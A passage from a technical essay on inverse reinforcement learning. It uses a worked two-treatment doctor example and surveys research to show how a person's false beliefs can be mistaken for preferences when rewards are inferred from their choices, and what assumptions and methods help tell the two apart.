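At b = 0 the predicted share of patients on A is 8%, far below the recorded 88%, so the algorithm raises b. The share reaches 50% at b = 0.05 and 88% at b = 0.09, where the algorithm stops. In the learned reward, prescribing A is worth nine percentage points of survival. That is the sum of the doctor's two mistakes, overestimating survival on A by 6 points and underestimating it on B by 3.

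The researcher could instead have used the rates the doctor believed in. The log-odds would then be 50 × (0.96 + b − 0.92), which equals 2 when b = 0.

| | Fitted with the true rates | Fitted with the believed rates |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred bonus for A | 0.09 | 0 |
| Value of A when planning with the true rates | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Value of B when planning with the true rates | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Recommended treatment | A | B |

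In the left-hand column, the algorithm has recorded a false belief as a preference. A planner that follows the inferred reward gives everyone A, and 900 of every 1,000 patients survive. That is slightly worse than the doctor's practice, which saves about 906, and much worse than giving everyone B, which saves 950.

Accurate survival figures don't help here because they are used both to infer the reward and to plan, and the two effects cancel. The lower A's true survival rate is, the larger the bonus needed to explain why the doctor chose it, and the planner then adds that bonus to the survival rate. When the reward function is this flexible and conditions stay the same, IRL reproduces the doctor's choices, as imitation would.

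A different value of β wouldn't change the recommendation, because the bonus that fits the record is 0.05 + 2/β, which always exceeds the five points by which B is better. More data wouldn't help either. The 95% confidence interval for the bonus runs from about 0.05 to 0.13 with 1,000 patients and from about 0.086 to 0.094 with 100,000, but the true bonus is zero. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) show how to compute valid confidence intervals for quantities that depend on an inferred reward, even with flexible machine learning models. They assume that the person plans with the actual transition probabilities, so their intervals account for limited data but not for false beliefs.

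The error also carries over to new conditions, and handling those is the main reason to infer a reward. If a new treatment C saved 97% of patients, the planner would still prefer A, at 0.99. It would switch from A to B only if A's true survival rate fell below 86%.

The two columns differ only in what they predict the doctor would do after seeing the true figures. The left-hand model already assumes that the doctor knows them, so it predicts no change. The right-hand model predicts that prescriptions of A would fall from 88% to 8%. Similarly, prescriptions of encainide and flecainide fell sharply after the trial, as one would expect if doctors had wanted their patients to live all along but had been misinformed. Given the death rates from the trial, IRL would have had to infer that the earlier prescribers valued the drugs themselves at more than 4.8 percentage points of survival.

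### How much the reward function can absorb

The algorithm mistook the false belief for a preference because the reward function included a bonus that could account for the doctor's choice. Suppose the researcher leaves out the bonus and allows only a weight, w, on survival. The log-odds are then 50 × w × (0.90 − 0.95), which equals 2 only if w = −0.8, so the algorithm, fitted to this one decision, would infer that the doctor wants patients to die.

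A single weight does much better on a broader record. Suppose the doctor makes ten equally common choices between pairs of treatments, each with a true gap of five points, and knows the true rates for nine of the pairs. The best-fitting weight is then about 0.67. This is below the correct value of 1 but still positive, so a planner with the true rates would recommend the better treatment in all ten cases, including the one the doctor gets wrong. The weight would turn negative only if the doctor were wrong about at least six of the ten pairs in the same way.

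A simple reward function shared across many decisions can therefore correct an isolated mistaken belief, though not a widespread one. However, it may leave out things people care about, such as side effects. Giving every treatment its own bonus would solve that problem, but each bonus could then encode a false belief about that treatment. A reward function as large as the Google Maps one can encode a mistaken belief about one bridge far more easily than a formula with a few weights for time and tolls.

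Steinhardt and Evans describe everyday versions of the same error. Someone walks to a café that has already closed, and an algorithm that assumes full knowledge infers that the person wanted a walk. Someone takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. They may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want it for its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had already described an IRL method that allows for misinformed and inconsistent people in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016).

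Checking how well a model predicts choices may not expose the mistake. In the two-treatment example, both fits predict the doctor's choices equally well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly, and a model in which the person is working toward the goal can do worse if it gets a few details wrong.

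They also ran a small simulation of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a model that assumed she plans optimally apart from random noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. A model that also allowed for the common tendency to overweight the present never did. Including this second explanation prevented a confident mistake, even though it was still uncertain which explanation was right.

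People can also be unaware of some of their options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper pack beside them. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices. In tests with simulated people, wrong assumptions about which options a person had considered usually didn't affect how well the robot then performed. In the worst cases, however, the robot's estimate of the reward moved towards the opposite of the true reward.

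### How far a small error can spread

The doctor's beliefs are several points off. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that the inferred reward isn't guaranteed to be very close to the true one even when q is very close to p.

The distance between two reward functions can be measured on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every possible policy in the same order and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. Consider an algorithm that has unlimited data and is right about how people choose, except that it assumes slightly wrong transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead to each state). However small the error, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5 across all possible reward functions. This theorem covers the standard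 assumptions in inverse reinforcement learning, including softmax choice. A wrong value of β, the softmax parameter for how consistently people choose the better option, does not change the inferred ranking of policies.

The proof relies on pairs of reward functions that are interchangeable under one mechanism and very different under another. Suppose that prescribing A also triggers a coin toss, which the doctor values at +1,000 for heads and −1,000 for tails. A doctor who thinks the coin is fair values the toss at zero and chooses as if it weren't there. If the coin actually lands heads 50.1% of the time, the toss is worth 2 on average, which is twice the value of a life in this example. A researcher who knows the true odds could explain the doctor's choices perfectly with a reward function that ignores the toss, but that function would rank the treatments quite differently from the doctor's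 true reward function.

Few real decisions involve enormous stakes that almost exactly cancel, so the theorem shows that there is no general guarantee but gives little information about typical errors. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a narrower set of candidate rewards might exclude the troublesome pairs, but the researcher would have to be sure that the set still contained the true reward. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found that the standard methods were sensitive to a wrong mechanism but supposed that a nearly correct one would lead to similar policies. That may often be true in practice, although the later theorem shows that it isn't true in general.

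Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they too describe a worst case. When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, they can take any set of recorded actions and construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the algorithm assumes, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. This person deviates from the algorithm's assumptions only at the exact actions in the record, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

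Their main result is an upper limit on the error under more natural conditions:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, averaged over the situations the person encounters. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, raising the parameter further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues admit that a simple navigation problem can violate this assumption.

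For false beliefs about the mechanism, they add a limit on D itself:

D ≤ 2 × |A| × R_max / (1 − γ)² × Δ

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and Δ is the largest total gap between the believed and assumed probabilities for any action. Halving Δ halves the limit. But the limit can be too loose to be useful when future rewards carry a lot of weight. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, the limit on D is 800. By comparison, D is only about 1.9 for the two-treatment doctor, whose policy differs drastically from a well-informed doctor's.

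The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula. In one set, a simulated person crossed a grid towards a goal, past lava, with a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction at each step. The person underestimated that risk and headed for the goal when a nearer, smaller prize was the better choice. An algorithm that assumes the person knows the risk infers that they want the goal more than they do. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the person's belief about the risk became less accurate.

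Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The algorithm's task was to infer where they were trying to land. Its estimates were poor when it assumed near-perfect play and improved steadily as the researchers made the assumed player more like the real ones.

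In both environments, the algorithm had to infer only one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. A false belief can distort a single number in only a few ways, so the results may not carry over to rewards with millions of parameters. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two rewards with very small values can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

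The two-treatment example gives the hopeful result limited support. In this example, the inferred bonus is exactly proportional to the doctor's mistakes. If both mistakes were half as large, the bonus would be 0.045, and the planner would value A at 0.945 and recommend B. The recommendation would therefore have been right if the doctor had been somewhat better informed, or if the researcher had had a reasonable estimate of the doctor's beliefs.

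Since then, most work has kept the assumption that people know the actual mechanism. In 2021, Viano and colleagues proposed an algorithm that is less sensitive to a wrong mechanism, and others have tried to estimate people's beliefs from their behaviour. But in their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust still found relatively little work on inferring rewards from people who choose imperfectly, or on telling whether people do so because of false beliefs or because they can't work out the best option.

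## Why choices alone do not separate beliefs from goals

A preference for treatment A and a mistaken belief about survival rates explain the doctor's prescriptions equally well. The same ambiguity arises whenever the reward function can take any value for each action in each situation, because every possible belief about how outcomes come about then has a reward function that explains the choices exactly.

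### A reward for every belief

Set β = 1 and take any policy π that gives every action some chance. Pick any believed mechanism q, however absurd, and any number V(s) for each situation. Then define

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × Σ q(s'|s,a) × V(s'), summed over the possible results s'

A softmax chooser with this reward function and this belief behaves exactly like π.

1. The chooser values an action at Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × Σ q(s'|s,a) × V(s'). The sums cancel, which leaves Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s).
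2. The exponential of this is π(a|s) × exp(V(s)). Added up over the actions, it comes to exp(V(s)), because the probabilities sum to 1. The logarithm of that total is V(s), so the numbers picked at the start are the values the chooser would compute. With γ below 1, no other set of values satisfies the equations.
3. The softmax probability of an action is exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), which is π(a|s).

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves this for the actual mechanism, and also proves that each choice of V determines only one reward function. The proof assumes nothing about the mechanism except that its probabilities are valid, so it also holds for a false belief.

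Even for a fixed q, then, any V is consistent with the choices. Setting V to zero everywhere gives r = log π, the reward function of someone who ignores the future and likes an action more the more often they take it. A person who always takes the best option reveals even less than a softmax chooser, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good and so fits any choices they make.

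Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n situations and k actions, a policy consists of n(k − 1) independent numbers, a reward function of nk, and a believed mechanism of nk(n − 1). For ten situations and three actions, the policy provides 20 known numbers, while the reward function and believed mechanism together contain 300 unknown ones. More data would make the 20 more precise but would not increase their number.

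For the doctor, the problem fits on one line. With survival counted as 1 and β = 50, a bonus b for prescribing A reproduces the log-odds of 2 whenever

b = 0.04 − (believed survival on A − believed survival on B)

| Believed survival on A and B | Bonus for A that fits | Predicted share on A once the doctor learns the true rates | Better treatment by this reward and the true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
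| 90% and 95% (the truth) | 0.09 | 88% | A |
| 93% and 93% | 0.04 | 38% | B |
| 96% and 92% | 0 | 8% | B |
| 99% and 90% | −0.05 | 1% | B |

All four rows describe a doctor who gives A to 88% of patients today.

Economists reached this conclusion first. Rawat and Rust credit several papers, including Rust's in 1994 and Magnac and Thesmar's in 2002, with showing that a policy doesn't determine the beliefs, rewards and discount factor behind it unless the researcher restricts them. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Charles Manski argued that because the same choices can fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, economists should ask people what probabilities they assign to outcomes instead of assuming that those probabilities are correct.

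### Simplicity does not pick the right explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing among the explanations by taking the simplest does not work. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes any false beliefs, biases and forgetfulness. If nothing restricts the planner, any reward function can fit any behaviour.

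Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Running a correct pair yields the person's policy, so no correct pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that limit:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.
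- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing what they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person has the negative of that reward function and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A realistic account of someone's goals and biases has to contain more than this, so it tends to be longer. Any account also has a mirror image that reverses both the goals and the planner and is barely longer. The doctor's mirror image wants patients to die, and believes that A saves 92% of them and B saves 96%. The log-odds of choosing A are still −50 × (0.92 − 0.96) = 2.

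Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the argument is not a complete proof. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true account is the shortest. But to do so, they would already need to know what a true account looks like, and that is the missing information. Watching the person in more situations may not help either, because the mirror-image doctor could hold reversed beliefs about every other treatment too.

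We dismiss the mirror-image doctor because of what we know about doctors, not because of anything in the prescriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call such knowledge a normative assumption. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests people share many of these assumptions. Their result is therefore a strong objection to inferring goals from behaviour and simplicity alone, but it leaves open how much a few modest assumptions would help.

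### What modest assumptions achieve

Assuming that doctors prefer survival to death rules out the mirror image, but it doesn't determine how much of the preference for A comes from liking A and how much from misjudging it.

Economists often assume they know the reward for one action, called the anchor action, in every situation. In a study Rawat and Rust describe, people reading serialised fiction online can stop at any point, and the researchers set the reward for stopping to zero. Knowing the anchor reward adds one equation per situation, which is exactly enough to determine V. Van der Laan and colleagues show that it is also enough to know the average reward in each situation under some reference policy. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed anchor reward is wrong, the model produces wrong rewards even though it still fits the choices perfectly.

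An anchor determines V but not q. The table above already included an anchor, the bonus of zero for treatment B, and four different beliefs still fit the choices.

Another option is to assume a limit on how badly people choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) sets an upper limit on each person's regret, then keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit. It computes regret using how outcomes actually come about, so the method tolerates false beliefs without modeling them.

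If we assume the doctor's regret is at most five percentage points of survival, the bonus for A could be anything from −0.7 to 47 points. That range contains the true value of zero, but B is the better treatment only if the bonus is below 5. A stricter limit of one point would narrow the range to between 3.9 and 13.4 points, which excludes zero because the doctor's actual regret is 4.4 points. Kim and colleagues assume that such limits are never too strict.

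Observing more people can narrow the range safely. Suppose a colleague with the same goals gives B to 90% of patients, and we know that this colleague's regret is at most one point. Combining this with the five-point limit for the first doctor shrinks the range to between −0.7 and 6.1 points. That is much narrower, but most of the new information came from knowing that the colleague chooses well.

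### Predictions that do not depend on the split

Some questions have the same answer under every explanation that fits. If the hospital pays a fee worth two percentage points of survival for each prescription of B, the log-odds of choosing A fall from 2 to 2 − 50 × 0.02 = 1, so A's share falls to 73%. This figure is the same for all four rows of the table. Likewise, if the hospital stopped stocking a third treatment, the ratio of A to B would stay at 7.4 to 1 under softmax choice, whatever the doctor believes or wants.

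Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, who found that important classes of such "what if" predictions hold up without full identification, while others depend heavily on the assumptions. Predictions about a changed mechanism usually depend heavily on them, as in the earlier coin-toss example. Predictions about how the doctor would respond to new information do too, which is why they range from 1% to 88% in the table.

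When decisions take several steps, even the effect of a fee may depend on q, because a later payment matters only to someone who expects to reach it.

Van der Laan and colleagues prove that using log π as the reward function gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, even though log π is generally not the person's true reward function. The result requires the same mechanism and discount factor as in the original record, and it assumes that the person knew that mechanism. In the doctor's case, this method rates giving everyone A as better than giving everyone B by 0.04, or four percentage points of survival, which is the doctor's own opinion of the difference. If the doctor cares only about survival, giving everyone B is actually better by five percentage points.

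### Known goals on several tasks

If a researcher already knows what people want, people's choices can reveal their beliefs. Rawat and Rust explain that the tennis study mentioned earlier relied on this. A server wants to win the game, so the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The state is the score, and the action is the direction of the serve. The server's choices then give information about how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. The researchers also had to restrict the form these beliefs could take.

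The earlier count shows why. Each task with a known reward function supplies n(k − 1) equations, while the belief contains nk(n − 1) unknown numbers. If the person holds the same belief in every task, the number of tasks has to be at least

k(n − 1) / (k − 1)

With ten situations and three actions, this is 13.5, so the researcher would need at least 14 tasks. Restrictions on the belief reduce the number considerably. For example, if each action can lead to only one of two known situations, each combination of situation and action has one unknown probability, and two tasks might be enough.

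Some equations may be redundant, so having enough of them doesn't guarantee a solution. Suppose we know that the doctor cares only about survival. We can then infer from the prescriptions that the doctor believes survival is four points higher on A than on B. A second task that made survival twice as important would double the log-odds but imply the same four-point difference, so it would add no information.

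The researcher could work out the doctor's beliefs if the doctor also chose between each treatment and a standard one that everyone knows saves 94% of patients. The doctor would pick A over the standard treatment 73% of the time, which is log-odds of 1, so the doctor believes A saves 0.94 + 1/50 = 96%. The doctor would pick B over it 27% of the time, so the doctor believes B saves 92%. This works because the researcher already knows what the doctor believes about the standard treatment.

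### The same person in different environments

In other cases the goal is unknown, but the researcher can watch the person pursue it under different mechanisms. Cao and colleagues showed that this can determine the reward function up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. The formula from the beginning of this section must give the same r in both environments, so

log π₁(a|s) − log π₂(a|s) = [V₂(s) − γ × Σ p₂(s'|s,a) × V₂(s')] − [V₁(s) − γ × Σ p₁(s'|s,a) × V₁(s')]

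Each combination of situation and action gives one equation, so there are nk equations and only 2n unknown values. The mechanisms p₁ and p₂ have to differ enough for the equations to be independent. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this condition in terms of V. Adding a constant must be the only way to change V₁ and V₂ so that the implied reward changes identically in both environments.

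Cao and colleagues also proved that the same mechanism with two different discount factors is enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Rolland and colleagues, extends the analysis to several experts who share a reward function. According to Rawat and Rust, it found that sufficiently varied mechanisms allow correct predictions in new environments even if part of the reward function is undetermined.

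The equation contains p₁ and p₂ because these methods assume that the person knows each mechanism. Suppose the doctor moves to a second hospital, where B still saves 95% of patients but A saves only 80%. A researcher who knows the true rates at both hospitals fits a weight w on survival and a bonus b for A:

log-odds of A = 50 × (w × (true survival on A − true survival on B) + b)

The correct answer is w = 1 and b = 0.

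| What the doctor believes | Log-odds of A at the two hospitals | Inferred w | Inferred b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rates at both hospitals | −2.5 and −7.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 points too high for A and 3 too low for B at both | 2 and −3 | 1 | 0.09 |
| The same rates at both, unaware that A does worse at the second | 2 and 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| The usual mistakes at the first hospital, the true rates at the second | 2 and −7.5 | 1.9 | 0.135 |

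A second hospital helps the researcher only if the doctor's beliefs are correct. If the doctor makes the same mistake at every hospital, it looks like a preference for A, however many hospitals the researcher adds. A doctor who never notices differences between hospitals appears not to care whether patients live. If the doctor knew the rates at some hospitals but not at others, choices at a third could reveal a problem, because no single w and b would fit all the choices. The researcher would still have to work out which assumption had failed.

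Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which a person gives demonstrations. This choice matters because demonstrations in one environment, however many there are, cannot distinguish between reward functions that would lead the person to follow the same policy there. Their algorithm first collects demonstrations in every available environment to roughly estimate the reward function, then repeatedly requests more where they should reveal most about what remains uncertain. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward function that transferred equally well.

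The method suits a robotics laboratory that can easily change an object's weight or friction, or a driving simulator that can change the road surface. Villin and colleagues assume that the expert acts optimally, apart from softmax noise, under every mechanism the learner selects. If the expert doesn't, the guarantee gains an error term proportional to the expert's suboptimality. With a human expert, an unusual mechanism may be the most informative one, but a person driving on simulated ice for the first time is less likely to know what the car will do. Practice before each recording would make the assumption of optimality more believable.

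### Choices among interventions

Beliefs about cause and effect become easier to separate from goals when people can choose among a wide range of interventions. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) consider someone who can rank every action that sets variables to particular values, including conditional actions such as giving a drug only if the fever is high. They prove that if the rankings satisfy certain axioms, the person acts as if maximising expected utility with a causal model, a probability for each possible set of background conditions, and a utility for each outcome. They also give the conditions under which the causal model is unique.

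One axiom, cancellation, requires a person's preferences to be consistent. Suppose two lists have the same number of actions, and in every possible situation both lists produce the same collection of interventions, but in a different order. Then the person cannot prefer every action in the first list to the action in the same position in the second.

The causal model comes from the person's indifference between options. If they are indifferent between "set Y to y" and "set Y to y and set Z to z", they must think that setting Y to y already makes Z equal z. For example, a doctor wants patients to survive, and one patient has a high fever and will die without treatment. Three cases of indifference are enough to draw a small diagram of the doctor's causal model.

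| The doctor is indifferent between | What the doctor believes |
|---|---|
| Giving the drug, and giving it while also bringing the fever down | The drug brings the fever down |
| Bringing the fever down, and bringing it down while also ensuring survival | Bringing the fever down saves the patient |
| Giving the drug while keeping the fever high, and doing that while also ensuring death | The drug saves patients only by lowering the fever |

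The diagram is drug → fever → survival. In the second row, a doctor who saw fever as only a by-product of the illness would much prefer to ensure survival as well, rather than being indifferent.

This avoids the earlier problem because some interventions set every variable in the diagram. Their results don't depend on what causes what, so how a person ranks them reveals that person's goals. Rankings of the remaining interventions can then reveal the person's beliefs. However, no doctor can choose to "ensure survival", so a hospital's records contain no choices like that. A researcher would have to ask about hypothetical cases and trust that the answers match how the doctor would act.

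Ellis and Thysen start from choices that people could actually make. A researcher changes the dataset that a person interprets with their causal diagram and observes how the person's choices change. Ellis and Thysen give the example of a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The drug is known to reduce plaque in the brain, and the doctor has data on 80 simulated patients, some of whom also have tangles, another kind of abnormal protein deposit.

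| | Healthy | Diseased | Share healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plaque nor tangles | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Plaque only | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| Tangles only | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Both | 9 | 21 | 30% |

If the doctor thinks that plaque causes tangles and also affects health directly, the doctor should compare all patients with plaque to all patients without it. Only 40% of patients with plaque are healthy, compared with 50% of those without, so the doctor should expect the drug to help. If the doctor instead thinks that tangles come first and influence both plaque and health, the doctor should compare patients with the same tangles. Among these patients, the share who are healthy is 10 percentage points higher for those with plaque, so the doctor should expect the drug to do harm.

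A doctor who prescribes the drug may think plaque causes tangles or may simply like the drug. Showing the doctor a second dataset, with 20 patients in each row and the same four percentages, can help distinguish these explanations. In this dataset, plaque and tangles are unrelated, and 50% of patients with plaque are healthy, compared with 40% of those without. A doctor who thinks plaque causes tangles would prescribe the drug after the first dataset and stop after the second. A doctor who thinks tangles come first wouldn't prescribe it after either, and one who just likes the drug might prescribe it after both.

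Ellis and Thysen prove that, with enough variation in the datasets, choices reveal the shortest causal chains the person sees between the action and the outcome, and which confounding variables the person adjusts for. Diagrams that share these features lead to the same predictions. The choices also reveal which outcome the person cares about. The theorem assumes the person cares about only one variable, which rules out a separate liking for the drug. The theorem also excludes diagrams in which two causes of the same variable have no arrow between them, such as the collider in Charles and Kendall's experiment.

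Knowing the diagram can change which policy makes sense. Ellis and Thysen describe a firm that is reluctant to hire minority workers. The firm may dislike employing them, or it may believe, perhaps wrongly, that they tend to lack education that makes workers productive. Scholarships for minority students could change the firm's behaviour if the reason is that belief, but do nothing if the reason is dislike.

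Both theorems recover the mechanism the person believes in, which may be quite different from the actual one. They also assume that people reason consistently with a single causal model, which Ambuehl and Huang's subjects did only approximately. A diagram recovered from real choices would probably simplify what the person thinks.

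## Ways to estimate what people believe about the effects of their actions

Reddy and colleagues developed an algorithm that infers a person's beliefs from their choices on tasks with known goals. It can handle problems such as steering a spacecraft. Other researchers have tried estimating beliefs and goals together, tracking how beliefs change over the years, or asking people what they expect.

### Fitting a belief to choices on known tasks

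The algorithm needs recorded choices on several tasks with known reward functions, such as the same game with the landing site in different places. It assumes that the person follows the softmax rule and that their believed mechanism, q, stays the same throughout. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for someone who has practised with a system but still finds it hard to control.

The actual mechanism, p, produced the recorded results, so they can't directly show the person's beliefs, q. The algorithm instead estimates q from the values the person seems to have placed on each action.

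1. Give each task i its own estimate of the action values, Q_i(s,a), stored in a table or a small neural network.
2. Use the softmax rule to turn those values into a probability for each action.
3. Represent q with a single set of parameters that all the tasks share.
4. For each situation and action, compute the Bellman error, δ_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) − Σ q(s'|s,a) × [r_i(s,a,s') + γV_i(s')], where V_i(s) = log Σ exp(Q_i(s,a)).
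5. Adjust the values and the belief together to minimise

cost = −Σ log π_i(a|s) + (ρ/2) × Σ δ_i(s,a)²

The first sum runs over the recorded choices and favours values that explain them. The second runs over all tasks, situations and actions, and ties the values to a single belief q, with a strength set by ρ. If every Bellman error is zero, the values are exactly those that someone with belief q and reward r_i would compute. If ρ = 0, the values could fit the choices perfectly and q could be anything.

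When there are infinitely many possible situations, the algorithm checks the Bellman error only at a random sample of them. It also simplifies q so that each action leads to one definite result.

### Why one task is not enough

Suppose someone in a computer game has four buttons and believes that each moves them in a different direction. There are 24 ways to match the buttons to the directions. If they press the red button when the goal is one step north, they evidently think the red button moves them north, which leaves 6 ways to match the other buttons. Seeing which button they press when the goal is one step east would leave 2 ways, and seeing which they press when it is one step south would leave only 1.

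Without the assumption that the buttons do different things, the algorithm might infer that someone who presses red in every square on the way to a distant goal believes red takes them there instantly. Reddy and colleagues warn that with only one task, the algorithm may settle on a belief of this kind, in which actions lead straight to the best possible result. More tasks help because the same belief has to explain the person's choices in all of them. If the person also presses red in one of those squares on the way to a different goal, red can't take them from that square to both goals.

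How many tasks the algorithm needs depends on how freely the belief can vary. Reddy and colleagues first tested it on a grid of 49 squares with four actions. By the count in the previous section, an unrestricted belief about this grid would require at least 64 tasks, and the grid has only 49 squares that could serve as targets. One remedy is to assume that the belief resembles the actual mechanism:

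q(s'|s,a) = Σ f(a'|s,a) × p(s'|s,a'), summed over the available actions a'

Here f(a'|s,a) is the probability that someone who takes action a expects it to do what a' really does. A person can be wrong about which action has which effect, but can't expect a result that no available action could produce. On the grid, this restriction cuts the number of unknowns from 9,408 to 588 and the minimum number of tasks from 64 to 4.

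The restriction also excludes some real mistakes. In the two-treatment example, the true survival rates are 90% and 95%, so a model with this restriction would have to keep the doctor's believed rates within that range. It couldn't represent the belief that A saves 96%, but it could still reproduce the doctor's choices, for instance with 95% for A and 91% for B.

In the grid experiments, simulated users had mixed up the buttons, some in the same way everywhere and some differently from square to square. The estimated beliefs became more accurate with more tasks. Assuming a belief close to p helped when the mix-up was the same everywhere, but its effect varied when the mix-up differed between squares.

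Another simulated user moved a point around a screen with the arrow keys. The keys changed the point's acceleration, but the user believed they set its speed directly and that there was no inertia, so the point kept overshooting its target. The algorithm inferred both mistaken beliefs, and correctly found no mistake in the user's beliefs about the part of the mechanism that the user understood.

Reddy and colleagues then used a recovered belief to infer unknown goals. On the grid, maximum-entropy IRL failed to learn the reward function of a user who had mixed up the buttons when it assumed the user knew p. It succeeded when it used the belief the algorithm had already estimated from known tasks.

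### Acting on what the person meant to do

An assistant can also use an estimate of someone's beliefs to help them directly, even without knowing their current goal. Each time the person acts, the assistant computes the results they expected. It then carries out the action whose actual results will be most similar, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Reddy and colleagues call this internal-to-real dynamics transfer.

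When the two-treatment doctor prescribes A, expecting 96% of patients to survive, the treatment with the closest actual survival rate is B, at 95%. When the doctor prescribes B, expecting 92%, the closest is A, at 90%. The assistant would therefore swap every prescription, giving B to 88% of patients instead of 12% and raising survival from 90.6% to 94.4%. Giving everyone B would raise survival to 95%, but the assistant only tries to match the outcome the doctor expected, so it also reproduces the doctor's inconsistency.

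### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who played Lunar Lander. Players had six actions, which fired different combinations of thrusters, and had to land between two flags that could be in any of nine places. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. Some started with assistance and others without it, so that improvement with practice would not distort the comparison.

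Seven numbers, including engine power and game speed, control the game's physics. The researchers drew 100 random settings of these numbers and represented a player's belief as a probability for each setting. Game speed mattered far more than the other six, so they also searched over speed alone. The players' unassisted actions best fit a game slower than the real one. Forces are weaker in a slower game, which fits the players' habit of flying as though gravity were weak and then hitting the ground.

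With assistance, players landed successfully much more often (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed much less often (F(1,11) = 126.33), with p < 0.0001 for both. The craft moved 30% more slowly on average, and players took 84 actions a minute instead of 18, which helped them keep it stable. They also rated the game differently.

| Average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | Without assistance | With assistance |
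|---|---|---|
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |

The improvement is large for such a small study, but it is only indirect evidence that the players believed the game was slower. Nobody knows the players' true beliefs, so Reddy and colleagues took the assistance's success as a sign that the estimate was accurate. But the assistance also slowed the craft down, which might help any struggling player, whatever they believe. A comparison with a different kind of assistance would have tested this.

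Slow reactions could also make someone play as if the game were slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues raise a related possibility, that people may know the real mechanism but plan with a simpler one because the full calculation is too hard. The estimate would then describe the simpler mechanism, which is enough to predict or assist them, but it would not reliably predict whether telling them the facts would change what they do.

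The belief models for continuous tasks had at most seven parameters, and Reddy and colleagues say that larger ones would need better ways of ruling out absurd beliefs. The researcher must also know how strongly the reward influences choice (β). If the two-treatment doctor chooses with log-odds of 2, the doctor believes the treatments differ by four points at β = 50, but by eight at β = 25. The algorithm can in principle run with unknown rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the correct belief too hard to learn.

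Earlier methods simplified the problem in other ways. Golub and colleagues estimated the internal models of people or animals controlling a brain–machine interface, assuming that the dynamics were linear. Rafferty and colleagues inferred students' misconceptions from their moves in educational games and chose hints accordingly. Their method picks from a list of candidate misconceptions, so someone has to think of the right one first.

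### Estimating goals and beliefs together

In most records of real decisions, people's goals are uncertain as well as their beliefs. Choices alone don't determine both, so a method that estimates them together needs an extra assumption.

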